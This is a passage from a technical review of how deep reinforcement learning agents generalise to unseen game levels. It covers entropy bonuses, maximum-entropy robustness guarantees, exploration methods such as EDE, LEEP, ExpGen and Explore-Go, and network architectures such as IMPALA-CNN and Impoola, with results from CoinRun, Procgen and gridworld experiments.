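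They switched the noise off before measuring performance, so the gains came from better training, not from random behaviour during the test. But they tested every agent in its training environment. Like Liu and colleagues' 2019 results for the entropy bonus, these findings explain how entropy can raise return but don't show that it reduces overfitting.

### A guarantee against some changes

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that maximum-entropy RL protects an agent against certain changes to its environment. Their first theorem is about changes to the reward. An adversary looks at the policy and replaces the reward function r with a worse one, r̃, within a budget B:

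E[ Σₜ log Σₐ exp( r(sₜ, a) − r̃(sₜ, a) ) ] ≤ B

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the inner sum. The budget limits how much the adversary can cut rewards. If all rewards are finite and the policy gives every action nonzero probability, there is a budget for which the worst return the adversary can cause equals the maximum-entropy objective with α = 1. Maximising this objective therefore also maximises the agent's worst-case return.

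The adversary's best choice is r̃ = r − log π(a|s), which adds the least reward to the actions the agent takes most often. In the earlier example with two actions, an agent that picks the better one with probability 0.73 faces a worst-case reward of about 1.31 for both, so the adversary cannot exploit a preference for either. An agent that almost always picks the better action is guaranteed a reward of only about 1.

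The second theorem covers changes to the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state. It has stricter conditions: every reward must be positive, the next state must have finite entropy, and the agent must train on a pessimistic version of the reward,

r̄ = (1/T) · log r + H(next state | s, a)

where T is the length of the episode. If p is the original dynamics and p̃ any altered dynamics within the adversary's budget, then

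min over p̃ of J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp( J(π; p, r̄) + log T )

Here J is again the maximum-entropy objective with α = 1. The adversary uses up its budget quickly if it makes common transitions rare. When the set of actions is finite, the budget is at least the policy's expected total entropy over an episode, so the guarantee for a more random policy covers larger changes.

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments support this. When they moved the hole in a peg-insertion task to the worst position within 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy agent could still insert the peg. When they shifted a puck while a robot was pushing it, only the agent trained with the largest entropy weight coped with the bigger shifts. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy agent kept its actions precise near penalised areas and varied them elsewhere, which let it get round a new obstacle. Adding equal noise everywhere to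 an ordinary agent's actions also got it round the obstacle, but sent it into the penalised areas.

The guarantee applies only loosely to held-out levels. It concerns the worst case among limited changes, which Eysenbach and Levine distinguish from average performance in new environments. CoinRun does not meet the conditions of the second theorem, because its reward is zero until the agent reaches the coin. The protection also requires a fairly large entropy weight, whereas most PPO experiments add an entropy bonus to the loss with a weight of 0.01 and leave the reward unchanged.

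### The CoinRun test

The main experimental evidence for randomness comes from Cobbe and colleagues (2019), who trained IMPALA-CNN agents on 500 CoinRun levels. They varied the entropy bonus in one set of runs, starting from their usual coefficient k_H of 0.01, and the level of action noise, ε, in another. They ran each setting three times, for 512 million steps instead of 256 million because the added randomness slowed learning.

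Increasing either the entropy bonus or the action noise could raise the held-out score by a similar amount, and both methods beat the four conventional remedies. Cobbe and colleagues give the scores for the different settings only as graphs, but their other results indicate how much improvement was possible. An agent with unlimited training levels solved 98.29% of held-out levels, about 18 percentage points more than the standard agent did after 256 million steps on 500 levels.

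The comparison with the other remedies is not quite fair, since only the dropout agents were also trained for 512 million steps. Longer training could have helped the agents with added randomness, although it could also have made them overfit more.

CoinRun may also be unusually easy for random agents. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2019), in *Rogue-Gym*, found that an agent choosing at random between moving right and jumping right completed about 62% of CoinRun levels. A policy can therefore be very random and still succeed in this game if it favours moving right. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary substantially between games and to be smaller in those that already contain a lot of randomness.

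Cobbe and colleagues had little success when they combined either kind of randomness with the other methods, and they did not know why. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that overconfidence is a separate fault from ordinary overfitting, since fixing both faults should help more than fixing one. The two kinds of remedy may act on the same fault, or the different sources of noise may interfere with each other.

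### Confident mistakes in Rogue-Gym

Rogue-Gym is a dungeon game in which the agent collects gold and looks for the stairs to the next floor. Kanagawa and Kaneko built it because no fixed pattern of moves works in every dungeon, unlike moving right in CoinRun. They trained PPO agents on 10, 20 or 40 dungeons and tested them on 1,000 others. The agents differed in their networks and regularisers, but all had an entropy bonus of 0.01.

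With 10 training dungeons, only the agent with an L2 penalty and the one with a β-VAE clearly beat random play on new dungeons. (A β-VAE is a network that learns a compressed description of the screen with separate features for separate properties.) The other agents did better than random play at first, then worse as their entropy fell. The two successful agents kept higher entropy.

For example, in one dungeon, an agent trained on 10 dungeons with no regulariser gave an 85% probability to moving left, away from both the gold and the stairs, and 0.1% to moving towards the gold. It later got stuck in a passage, and its average score there was 0.6. An agent trained on 40 dungeons with an L2 penalty scored 503.9, but the difference could come from the penalty, the extra training dungeons or both.

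With 20 and 40 training dungeons, the L2 agent again generalised best and had the highest or nearly the highest entropy. But its entropy was about the same in both cases, while its held-out scores differed. The β-VAE agent had a similar entropy to the L2 agent but generalised much worse. Kanagawa and Kaneko concluded that randomness matters and that some other factor must also affect generalisation.

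Even the first half of that conclusion rests only on a correlation, because they never varied the entropy bonus. The L2 penalty may have improved generalisation and raised entropy separately. Smaller weights tend to bring the network's scores for different actions closer together, which makes the policy more random whether or not the randomness improves generalisation.

### What recent tests add

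Controlled tests of the entropy coefficient on held-out levels are still rare. The closest recent one is Choe and Kim's 2025 study, which compared PPO with a form of maximum-entropy RL on all 16 Procgen games. They trained on 200 levels and tested on 100 unseen ones, with ten runs per setting. PPO's entropy coefficient was 0.001 or 0.01.

Their own method drops the bonus and estimates future reward and future entropy separately. It discounts entropy by a factor of 0.8 per step, so entropy three steps ahead counts for about half. Its average normalised score on unseen levels was 0.54, against 0.42 for PPO. The largest gains included 116% in Plunder, 60% in Dodgeball and 55% in BigFish.

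This is good evidence that the way an algorithm uses entropy matters across many games, but weaker evidence about overfitting, because returns on training levels rose too. Choe and Kim also tuned their method on three of the games, including Dodgeball and BigFish. Neither PPO bonus was above 0.01, so a larger one might have helped, as it did on CoinRun.

A 2026 study by Keshari casts doubt on entropy as a measure of how random an agent's behaviour is. Depending on the game, only 4 to 11 of Procgen's 15 actions have distinct effects. In Miner, for example, three actions move the agent left, so a policy that chooses equally among them has an entropy of ln 3 (about 1.10) even though it always moves left. In the eight games Keshari examined, 32% to 66% of the measured entropy came from choosing among actions with identical effects. An entropy bonus can therefore reward variation that has no effect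 in the game.

Keshari kept the entropy bonus at 0.01 throughout, so these experiments don't test other values. Agents with high entropy succeeded in one game and failed in another. After 8 million steps, the Miner agents had an entropy of 2.09 and scored 5.93 on held-out levels, about five times the random floor. The Heist agents had an entropy of 2.57, close to the maximum, and scored 2.88, indistinguishable from the random floor of 3.15.

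The generalisation gap in Heist is particularly hard to explain by policies becoming too certain. In longer runs of 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel, the agents' return on training levels reached 6.94, well above the 3.54 that a random policy gets on those levels. Their held-out return stayed at about 3.00. The gap was large even though the policies' entropy declined only slightly and they never became very certain. Some of the remaining entropy was spread over equivalent actions, but a lack of randomness can hardly be the whole explanation.

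### Too much randomness, or randomness in the wrong place

Maximum-entropy RL can discourage an agent from finishing its task, because the agent receives an entropy reward at every step until the episode ends. Choe and Kim showed this in an empty room where the shortest route to the goal takes 10 steps. With an entropy weight of 0.002, an agent trained on the plain entropy reward took 10.03 steps on average. At 0.003 it took 147.58, because it had learned to wander. When they estimated entropy separately, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent took only 11.84 steps even at a weight of 0.004.

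The useful range of coefficients can be just as narrow in language models. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy grew out of control at a coefficient of 0.005 but not at 0.001. However, *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) found that a larger coefficient raised test accuracy on harder mathematics problems.

Tasks that require precision expose a different problem. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with actions between −1 and 1. The agent's first action takes it to a good state or a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The agent should therefore choose the good state and then act precisely.

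With an entropy weight of 1, the bad state becomes more valuable than the good one. Ignoring a small discount, the good state is worth 1 + ln 0.2, or about −0.61, because the agent must keep to a narrow range of actions. The bad state is worth −1 + ln 2, or about −0.31, because the agent can act as randomly as it likes. SAC did learn to choose the bad state, while PPO learned to choose the good one. More training would not help SAC, since the bad state is better under its objective.

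Zhang and colleagues also found the problem in a more realistic task, in which a four-rotor drone had to follow a path. SAC learned to control the drone in a simplified simulation but always failed with realistic physics, where PPO could succeed. These results show that a large entropy weight can make an agent less competent, which is a poor starting point for generalisation, although the experiments did not test agents on held-out levels.

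Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that an agent trained with an entropy bonus or similar noise can do arbitrarily worse on unseen levels than the best possible policy. This can happen because these methods take no account of what the agent knows. An agent should go straight for the exit in a maze much like its training mazes, but try different routes in an unfamiliar one. It doesn't learn to distinguish the two from an ordinary entropy bonus.

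Their alternative, LEEP, trains four PPO policies on different random subsets of the training levels. To combine them, it takes the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The agent therefore acts decisively where the policies agree and stays random where they disagree. During training, LEEP also penalises each policy for diverging from the combined one.

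In 2021 Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games against PPO with an entropy bonus. With 200 training levels, LEEP had a higher held-out return in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's held-out return fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP's did not. Combining four policies without the penalty also beat PPO, but by less, so part of LEEP's benefit comes from having several policies.

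Unlike LEEP, which makes the agent's randomness depend on its uncertainty, methods that maximise state entropy aim to send the agent to unfamiliar parts of its training levels. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), policies trained this way had a smaller generalisation gap than PPO in every Procgen game except Ninja.

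## Exploring more of the training environments

Wider exploration is meant to address a weakness in the training objective. Once an agent has found a good route through a training level, learning about the rest of the level does not increase its training return, even though a new level may require that knowledge.

### A grid with two starting squares

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used a 5 × 5 grid to make their case. During training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is four steps away along the same edge. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and each step that doesn't reach it gives −0.04. The test changes only the starting position, which is now the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight steps away. An agent that can't find the goal from there gets a return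 of −10 when the episode ends after 250 steps.

The agent has no neural network. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return Q(s,a) for each action in each square. After every step, it moves one entry towards the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next square, s′:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )

A table has no features that could overfit, so weight penalties, dropout and augmentation would have no effect. The agent learns about a square by visiting it and the squares beyond it.

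Jiang and his co-authors compared two ways of exploring. One was epsilon-greedy noise. The other, count-based exploration, takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · √( log t / N(s,a) )

where t is the number of steps so far and N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that square. The bonus shrinks whenever the agent tries an action and slowly grows while it neglects one, so the agent keeps going back to neglected squares long after it has found the goal.

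They tried ten settings of each method, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes per setting, and kept the setting with the best test return. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the count-based agent also reliably took a best route, while the epsilon-greedy agent did much worse on average and varied widely between runs. Even at its best setting, ε = 0.9, where it acted at random nine times out of ten, the epsilon-greedy agent did not learn enough about the far side of the grid. The results were similar in a 7 × 7 grid where the start stayed the same but wind could blow the agent two squares off course during the test.

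How an agent learns from its experience also mattered. A policy-gradient method and Sarsa(λ) both beat epsilon-greedy Q-learning, although they explored in equally simple ways. They learn from a whole route at once, so a reward sooner affects what they learn about rarely visited squares. Neither did as well as count-based exploration.

The grid is also an easy case, because the agent could have walked to the test corner during training. Jiang and colleagues argue that larger games resemble it in one respect: different levels can lead to the same or similar situations. In BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. If the nearest small fish is always above the agent in training, "swim up" works as well as "avoid big fish", and the agent cannot tell the two rules apart. An agent that also tries longer routes will encounter big fish from several directions and learn to avoid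 them.

### Measuring what the agent does not know

Counting visits works poorly when the agent observes screen images, because it rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble), which sends the agent towards actions with high epistemic uncertainty. EDE extends QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts the distribution of possible returns for each action as 200 quantiles. It uses five output networks, or heads, which share one encoder but start from different random weights and train on different batches of experience.

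Let θᵢⱼ be the j-th quantile that head i predicts for an action, θ̄ⱼ the average of that quantile over the heads, and Q the average of all the quantiles. Then

epistemic variance = average over i and j of ( θᵢⱼ − θ̄ⱼ )²

irreducible variance = average over j of ( θ̄ⱼ − Q )²

The epistemic variance measures how much the heads' predictions differ, and the irreducible variance measures the spread of returns that their predictions have in common. If every head predicts that an action will return either 0 or 10, with equal probability, the epistemic variance is 0 and the irreducible variance is 25. If there are just two heads, and one assigns probability 1 to a return of 4 while the other assigns probability 1 to a return of 6, the epistemic variance is 1 and the irreducible variance is 0.

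This separation matters when an agent trains on many levels, because the same screen can lead to different returns in different levels and the agent may be unable to tell which level it is in. An agent that sought out all uncertainty would keep returning to such screens and learn nothing from them. EDE's agent instead takes the action with the highest sum of Q and a multiple of the epistemic standard deviation. It plays 64 copies of the game at once, and the multiple ranges from about 0.5 to 18 across them, with larger multiples producing more exploration. Some copies therefore keep exploring after the agent has mastered its training levels, which helps the network retain what it has learned about rarely visited situations.

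In 2023 Jiang and colleagues trained EDE on 200 levels of each Procgen game. Its median normalised score on held-out levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, and its mean was similar to that of IDAAC, then the strongest PPO-based method. Removing either the uncertainty bonus or the variation between copies lowered the score. Two older methods that explore according to total uncertainty did worse than plain DQN, although they work well on Atari.

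They also tested EDE on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. They used Rainbow, an existing DQN-based agent, and changed only how it explored. After a million steps, the modified agent scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for the original Rainbow, 4.6% for PPO and 10.0% for DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game. Because Crafter has no fixed set of training levels, this result shows faster learning across many worlds but cannot show less overfitting.

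In Procgen too, EDE might do better on new levels only because it learns more in training. The average returns of PPO and EDE in nine of the games help to settle this question.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, held-out levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
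| Ninja | 7.3 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Jumper | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

EDE's biggest successes came with much higher training returns. In BigFish, its return on training levels was triple PPO's, while the generalisation gap was almost the same (5.4 for EDE, 5.5 for PPO). In Ninja, Climber and Jumper, EDE did better than PPO on the training levels and about the same on held-out ones, so its gap was larger. In Heist, it matched PPO on training levels and did worse on held-out ones. The comparison is imperfect because EDE and PPO are different kinds of algorithm, but it suggests that much of EDE's advantage comes from better training. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation and their own can both be true. In their comparison of seven other algorithms,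 training and held-out returns rose together almost one for one in many Procgen games.

EDE learned very little in Miner and Chaser, and its held-out returns in Maze and Heist were below the level that Procgen's designers treat as trivial. Jiang and colleagues point out that other value-based methods also fail in these four games, all of which require long-range planning.

### Unknown levels in plain view

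EDE explores only during training. However thoroughly it explores, the agent will meet levels that it does not fully understand. To work out how it should behave there, Ghosh and colleagues used a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that determines what will happen.

In Ghosh and colleagues' clothing task, the picture fully determines the correct label. But the agent trained on only 10,000 pictures, and many different labelling rules would fit all of them. To the agent, labelling a new picture is like playing a game in which someone has secretly picked one of those rules. They call this an epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited training.

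More generally, let D be everything the agent could learn from its training levels, and P(M|D) the probability that the true environment is M, given D. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP begins with a random draw of M from this distribution. M stays fixed, and the agent sees the current state s but never M itself. A policy's value is its average return over the possible environments:

J(π) = Σ P(M|D) · R(π, M)

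If the agent's prior beliefs are correct, its expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in the true environment, including new levels. The best policy for unseen levels is therefore the best policy for the epistemic POMDP. This policy generally needs memory, because early events in an episode give evidence about which environment the agent is in.

A small guessing task shows how much memory helps. Suppose that, given the agent's training, a label is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the agent can keep guessing until it is right. An agent that always guesses A will never be right in the 40% of cases where the label is B.

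By Ghosh and colleagues' square-root rule, an agent without memory should guess A about 55% of the time. The expected number of guesses is then

0.6/0.55 + 0.4/0.45 ≈ 1.98

Tossing a fair coin would take 2 guesses on average, so the best random policy, which takes 1.98, is hardly an improvement. An agent that remembers its first guess can try A and then B, which takes an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 guesses. It therefore makes 0.4 wrong guesses on average instead of 0.98.

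Sometimes the best action is one that no agent trained in a single environment would choose. Suppose one action earns 1 in environment X and −2 in environment Y, a second action earns the reverse, and waiting earns 0. If X and Y are equally likely, each of the risky actions earns −0.5 on average, so the agent should wait. But an agent trained to maximise its return in only one of the environments would never learn to wait, because another action earns 1 there, so combining several such agents would not help.

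In LEEP, Ghosh and colleagues combine four policies trained on different subsets of the levels. The subsets substitute for random draws from P(M|D), and one limitation of the method is that four draws approximate this distribution only crudely. The way of combining the policies also matters. In Maze, taking the highest probability that any policy gave each action worked better than averaging the four.

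Later experiments on all 16 Procgen games were less favourable to LEEP than the original tests on four. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), LEEP solved more held-out levels than PPO in Maze (66% against 56%) and Heist (45% against 24%), but its return was lower in Miner (1.1 against 7.8) and StarPilot (3.2 against 24.9).

### Exploring during the test

When LEEP's policies disagree, the agent acts more or less at random, so it gathers information about the level slowly. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* introduces ExpGen, which instead switches to a policy that has learned to explore.

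The argument for more exploration begins with an objection to invariance, the idea behind data augmentation that an agent will generalise if it learns to ignore irrelevant detail. If an agent in a maze sees its own position but neither the walls nor the goal, it has almost nothing to misuse. With a memory, though, it can still learn its training mazes by bumping into walls, working out from its movements which maze it is in, and following the route it has memorised. In the experiment, such an agent solved 85% of its 128 training mazes but did no better than a random policy on new ones.

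An agent needs to see the walls to plan a route through a new maze, so the experiment, which hides them, does not prove that invariance fails when they are visible. It does show that removing visual detail cannot prevent memorisation by itself. Results from the ordinary Maze game also suggest that invariance is not enough. The version of DrAC that chooses its augmentation automatically solved 63% of held-out mazes, only 7 percentage points more than PPO.

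ExpGen's designers looked for a behaviour that would be harder to memorise than the route to a goal, and chose exploration itself. They trained a policy to maximise state entropy, ignoring the game's own rewards. Measuring state entropy directly would require the probability of every possible screen, so they estimated it from distances. If an agent spreads its visits evenly, each screen it sees will be far from the most similar earlier ones. The reward at step t is

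r(sₜ) = log ‖ sₜ − sₜ′ ‖

where sₜ′ is the second most similar screen from earlier in the same episode, after shrinking both images to 21 × 21 pixels. The policy has a memory, so that it can keep track of where it has been. In Maze, it learned to visit the whole level while avoiding the goal, because reaching the goal would end the episode and stop the reward.

With 200 training levels of Maze, the exploring policy's reward was 1.7% lower on held-out levels than on training levels, compared with 38.8% lower for a policy trained to reach the goal. The corresponding figures were 8.5% and 27.5% in Jumper, and 4.3% and 13.1% in Miner. The exploring policy was also good at its task, scoring over 90% as much as a hand-written wall-following program in Maze.

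The 1.7% figure is probably too low. When the experimenters compared different choices of neighbour, the gap in Maze was 7.7% for the second most similar screen and 12.7% to 19.7% for the others. The percentages also refer to different rewards, so they are not strictly comparable, but all the exploration gaps are well below 38.8%. ExpGen's designers suggest that exploration generalises because the policy holds no information about where the rewards were in its training levels, but they have not proved this.

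Exploration does not finish a level, so ExpGen also trains ten ordinary PPO policies. At each step of a test episode, if enough of the ten pick the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the exploring policy takes over for a short, random number of steps, which should bring the agent to a place where enough of them agree again. The number is random because a fixed one could leave the agent stuck between two squares, with the exploring policy moving it one way and the other policies moving it back.

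In these 2023 experiments, ExpGen solved 83% of held-out mazes, compared with LEEP's 66%, and 74% of held-out Heist levels. The Heist result is still notable because PPO did no better than a random policy on held-out levels of that game in Keshari's 2026 experiments. ExpGen scored only slightly higher than PPO on the training mazes (96% against 91%), so better training performance explains little of its 27-point advantage on new mazes. When PPO's training time was doubled to 50 million steps, it solved 58% of new mazes.

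In Maze, a version of ExpGen that acted at random instead of exploring when its ten policies disagreed solved 62% of the held-out mazes. Giving a single PPO agent a memory did not help, and it solved 54%. An agent trained on a weighted sum of the exploration and game rewards did better than PPO but worse than ExpGen. ExpGen apparently needs both its learned exploration and some means of recognising when to use it.

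The benefit was much smaller elsewhere. On held-out levels, ExpGen's return was 6.7 against PPO's 5.8 in Jumper, and 8.0 against 7.8 in Miner. In Plunder it did worse than PPO, 5.5 against 7.8. Invariance methods were clearly ahead in several games where colours and backgrounds vary a lot. ExpGen's designers also tried combining the two approaches by building the ensemble from IDAAC agents.

### Levels that exploration cannot reach

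Exploration helps in the 5 × 5 grid because the agent can visit the test corner during training. It is less clear why visiting more of the training mazes should help with a maze that is not among them. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between these cases. A state is reachable if some sequence of actions can lead to it from the start of a training level. A level is reachable if it starts in a reachable state, and unreachable otherwise. An agent that acts perfectly in every reachable state will solve every reachable level, even if it has only memorised what to do, but it may still fail on unreachable levels. The paper treats all of Procgen's held-out levels as unreachable.

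They use a cross-shaped grid to explain how exploration can help even there. The agent must get to the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent on a different arm of the cross, so the agent can choose the right action from the colour alone. But if it moves between the ends of the arms in every level, it will see each colour on each arm, and colour will no longer predict the right action. In tests on a background colour absent from training, ordinary PPO often failed despite near-perfect training scores, while an agent that explored did much better.

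Exploration therefore works here as a form of data augmentation. An exploring agent finds its own variations in the training levels, whereas DrAC's designers had to choose alterations that they knew would not change the right action.

The Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration, lasting a random number of steps up to a fixed limit. The ordinary agent then takes over, treats its current state as the start of the level, and learns only from what happens after that. This suits PPO because all the experience it learns from still comes from its own policy.

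Explore-Go's 2024 results on Procgen were disappointing. With 200 training levels, its held-out returns were similar to PPO's in 11 of the 16 games. It appeared to do better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, and slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja. In the three games where it seemed to do better, other objects move by themselves, so the situation changes even if the agent hardly moves. Weltevrede and colleagues suspected that their exploring agent was not exploring very well.

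*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, a follow-up by Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), found another difficulty in Four Rooms, a small grid world where an agent must find its way through doorways to a goal. Adding some random moves to a DQN agent's experience barely changed its training performance and slightly improved its performance on unreachable levels, but made its value estimates for the training levels less accurate.

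The cause is that DQN values an action by adding the reward to its own estimate for the best action in the next state. An exploring agent often reaches a new state and then takes a different action, so it learns from an estimate that remains untested. Exploration can therefore remove one misleading pattern, such as the link between colour and action, but introduce others through wrong values. Explore-Go avoids most of this because, after exploring, the agent tries to reach the goal from its new position and learns what that position is worth.

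A comparison with part of EDE supports this explanation. Weltevrede and colleagues gave DQN one component of EDE, which varies the amount of exploration across parallel copies of the game. This agent visited more of Four Rooms than the Explore-Go agent, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse on unreachable levels. A DQN agent with a much larger exploration bonus also explored more widely than Explore-Go but generalised less well. The experiments did not isolate the effect of value accuracy or test the complete EDE method.

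These results are also the best evidence that exploration does more than improve training. With PPO in Four Rooms, Explore-Go lowered training performance but raised performance on unreachable levels. In a first-person labyrinth built with the ViZDoom game engine, agents with and without Explore-Go performed about equally well in training, but those with it performed significantly better on unreachable levels. Better training cannot account for either result. However, the evidence comes mostly from tasks where the agent has to reach a particular place or position, and the follow-up did not retest Procgen, where the original results were weakest.

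### The price of exploring

All three methods need extra computation. A training step of EDE took about 2.5 times as long as one of QR-DQN. Using three heads instead of five reduced this to about 1.7 times, with comparable results. ExpGen trains eleven networks, compared with one for PPO, and runs them all during the test. With PPO, Explore-Go needs a second agent to explore, and the main agent learns nothing from the explorer's steps. Weltevrede and colleagues counted those steps in their comparisons, so the main agent achieved its gains with less training data than the ordinary agent had.

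Games where a wrong move ends the episode are a more serious difficulty. If Explore-Go's explorer dies, the episode ends before the main agent learns anything from it. In Procgen, the explorer could have control for up to 200 steps. ExpGen's explorer has an incentive to stay alive, because death stops its reward, but it has the same incentive to avoid the goal. On an unfamiliar level, it may also fail to recognise a danger in time.

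ExpGen's settings suggest that exploring during the test is useful only in some games. For each game, its designers chose how many of the ten policies had to agree: eight in Heist, six in Maze, and only one in CoinRun, StarPilot, BossFight, FruitBot and Leaper. A single policy always agrees with itself, so the exploring policy had practically no role in those five games. For situations where a mistake could be disastrous, the designers propose, but did not test, adding several estimates of each action's advantage to the method so that the agent can rule out exploratory moves that look dangerous.

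## Choosing a network that generalises

The remedies so far change an agent's training data, objective or behaviour, and most do not change the structure of its network. But two networks can fit the same training levels equally well and still act differently on a new level, so some researchers look for a structure that makes an agent more likely to learn rules that also work on new levels.

### Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN

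A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, so a filter that detects a saw can detect it anywhere on the screen. Nature-CNN stacks three of these layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters. IMPALA-CNN has 15, in three blocks. Each block starts with a convolutional layer and a pooling step, which halves the image's width and height by keeping the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Two residual units follow, with two convolutional layers each. A residual unit adds its input x to whatever its layers compute:

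y = x + F(x)

In a residual block, the layers only have to learn a correction to the block's input. The training signal can also bypass these layers on its way to earlier ones, which makes a deep network easier to train.

In 2019 Cobbe and colleagues repeated their CoinRun experiment with IMPALA-CNN. The table compares the two networks by the percentage of held-out levels they solved and by their generalisation gap.

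| Training levels | Nature-CNN, held-out | IMPALA-CNN, held-out | Nature-CNN, gap | IMPALA-CNN, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.79 | 66.58 | 32.66 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 70.54 | 80.25 | 27.31 | 18.91 |
| 1,000 | 72.51 | 84.84 | 23.19 | 12.87 |
| 2,000 | 75.60 | 90.92 | 17.05 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 78.35 | 95.87 | 11.83 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 87.58 | 97.77 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 90.04 | 98.29 | 0.83 | −0.18 |

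With 100 training levels, both networks solved over 99% of those levels and about 67% of new ones, so a better structure apparently helps only when the training levels are varied enough.

With 500 levels, the two networks still fitted their training levels about equally well (97.85% for Nature-CNN and 99.16% for IMPALA-CNN), but IMPALA-CNN solved almost 10 percentage points more of the held-out levels, which is good evidence that it generalised better. The results for larger training sets are harder to interpret. With 4,000 levels, IMPALA-CNN led by 17.5 points on held-out levels but also by 7.5 points on training levels. With unlimited levels, where neither network could memorise anything useful, it still led by 8 points, so it had also learned the game better. The networks differ in depth, number of filters and residual connections, and the comparison does not show which of these mattered.

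### Larger networks

IMPALA-CNN's results contradict the traditional view of overfitting, which is that a larger network will have a larger generalisation gap because it can memorise more. Cobbe and colleagues also tested an even larger network, IMPALA-Large, which has five blocks instead of three and twice as many channels (the feature maps that a layer produces) throughout. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, it generalised better than IMPALA-CNN. Still larger networks brought diminishing returns and could take much longer to train.

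In the 2019 Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the number of channels in IMPALA-CNN by 2 and by 4, which multiplies the number of weights by about 4 and 16. The wider networks had higher held-out returns after training on 500 levels of each game, although some games benefited much more than others. They also learned faster on unlimited levels, so their higher held-out returns may be partly or wholly due to better learning rather than better generalisation. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train on Procgen, so its low held-out returns there are poor evidence about overfitting.

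A small network may overfit because it cannot learn a rule that covers hundreds of varied levels and memorises them instead. The CoinRun scores are consistent with this. As the training set grew from 100 levels to 8,000, Nature-CNN's training score dropped from 99% to 89%, while IMPALA-CNN's stayed at about 98%. All these networks stayed the same size throughout training, whereas some networks used in staged training grow as the agent learns.

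### Averaging over positions

Extra weights can also be in the wrong place. IMPALA-CNN turns a 64-by-64 image into an 8-by-8 grid with 32 features at each position. It flattens the grid into a list of 2,048 numbers and connects every number to each of 256 units:

8 × 8 × 32 × 256 = 524,288 weights

This layer holds about 84% of the network's parameters. It also has separate weights for every position, so what the agent learns about an enemy at the top left of the screen may not apply to the same enemy at the bottom right.

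Global average pooling replaces each of the 32 feature maps with its average over all 64 positions. Only 32 numbers remain to connect to the 256 units:

32 × 256 = 8,192 weights

The difference grows with image size. At 128 by 128 pixels, the grid is 16 by 16 and flattening requires 2,097,152 weights, four times as many as before, while averaging still requires 8,192.

Averaging over the final grid discards where each feature occurred, but the features can still carry the positional information that a game depends on. Each feature comes from convolutional layers before the averaging and can draw on a large part of the image. It can therefore represent "an enemy just above the player", and averaging preserves that information. Convolutional layers can also encode absolute positions by using the blank padding around the edges of the image.

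Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) got the idea for Impoola, which adds global average pooling to IMPALA-CNN, from a programming mistake. They had meant to prune weights throughout IMPALA-CNN, but their program removed nearly all the weights in the layer after flattening and none elsewhere, and the agent still played well.

The Impoola experiments covered all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels and five runs per game. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on held-out levels than IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer parameters. At twice the standard width, IMPALA-CNN was only slightly behind Impoola on training levels but clearly behind on held-out ones, which suggests that Impoola improves generalisation. In hard mode, with 1,000 training levels, Impoola scored higher on both training and held-out levels. It also scored higher with unlimited training levels, despite having 409,488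 parameters to IMPALA-CNN's 1,441,680. Pooling therefore improves learning as well.

Trumpp and colleagues tested whether pooling made the policy less sensitive to position by shifting the fish in BigFish across a fixed background and measuring how much the action probabilities changed. The probabilities changed a lot with IMPALA-CNN and much less with Impoola.

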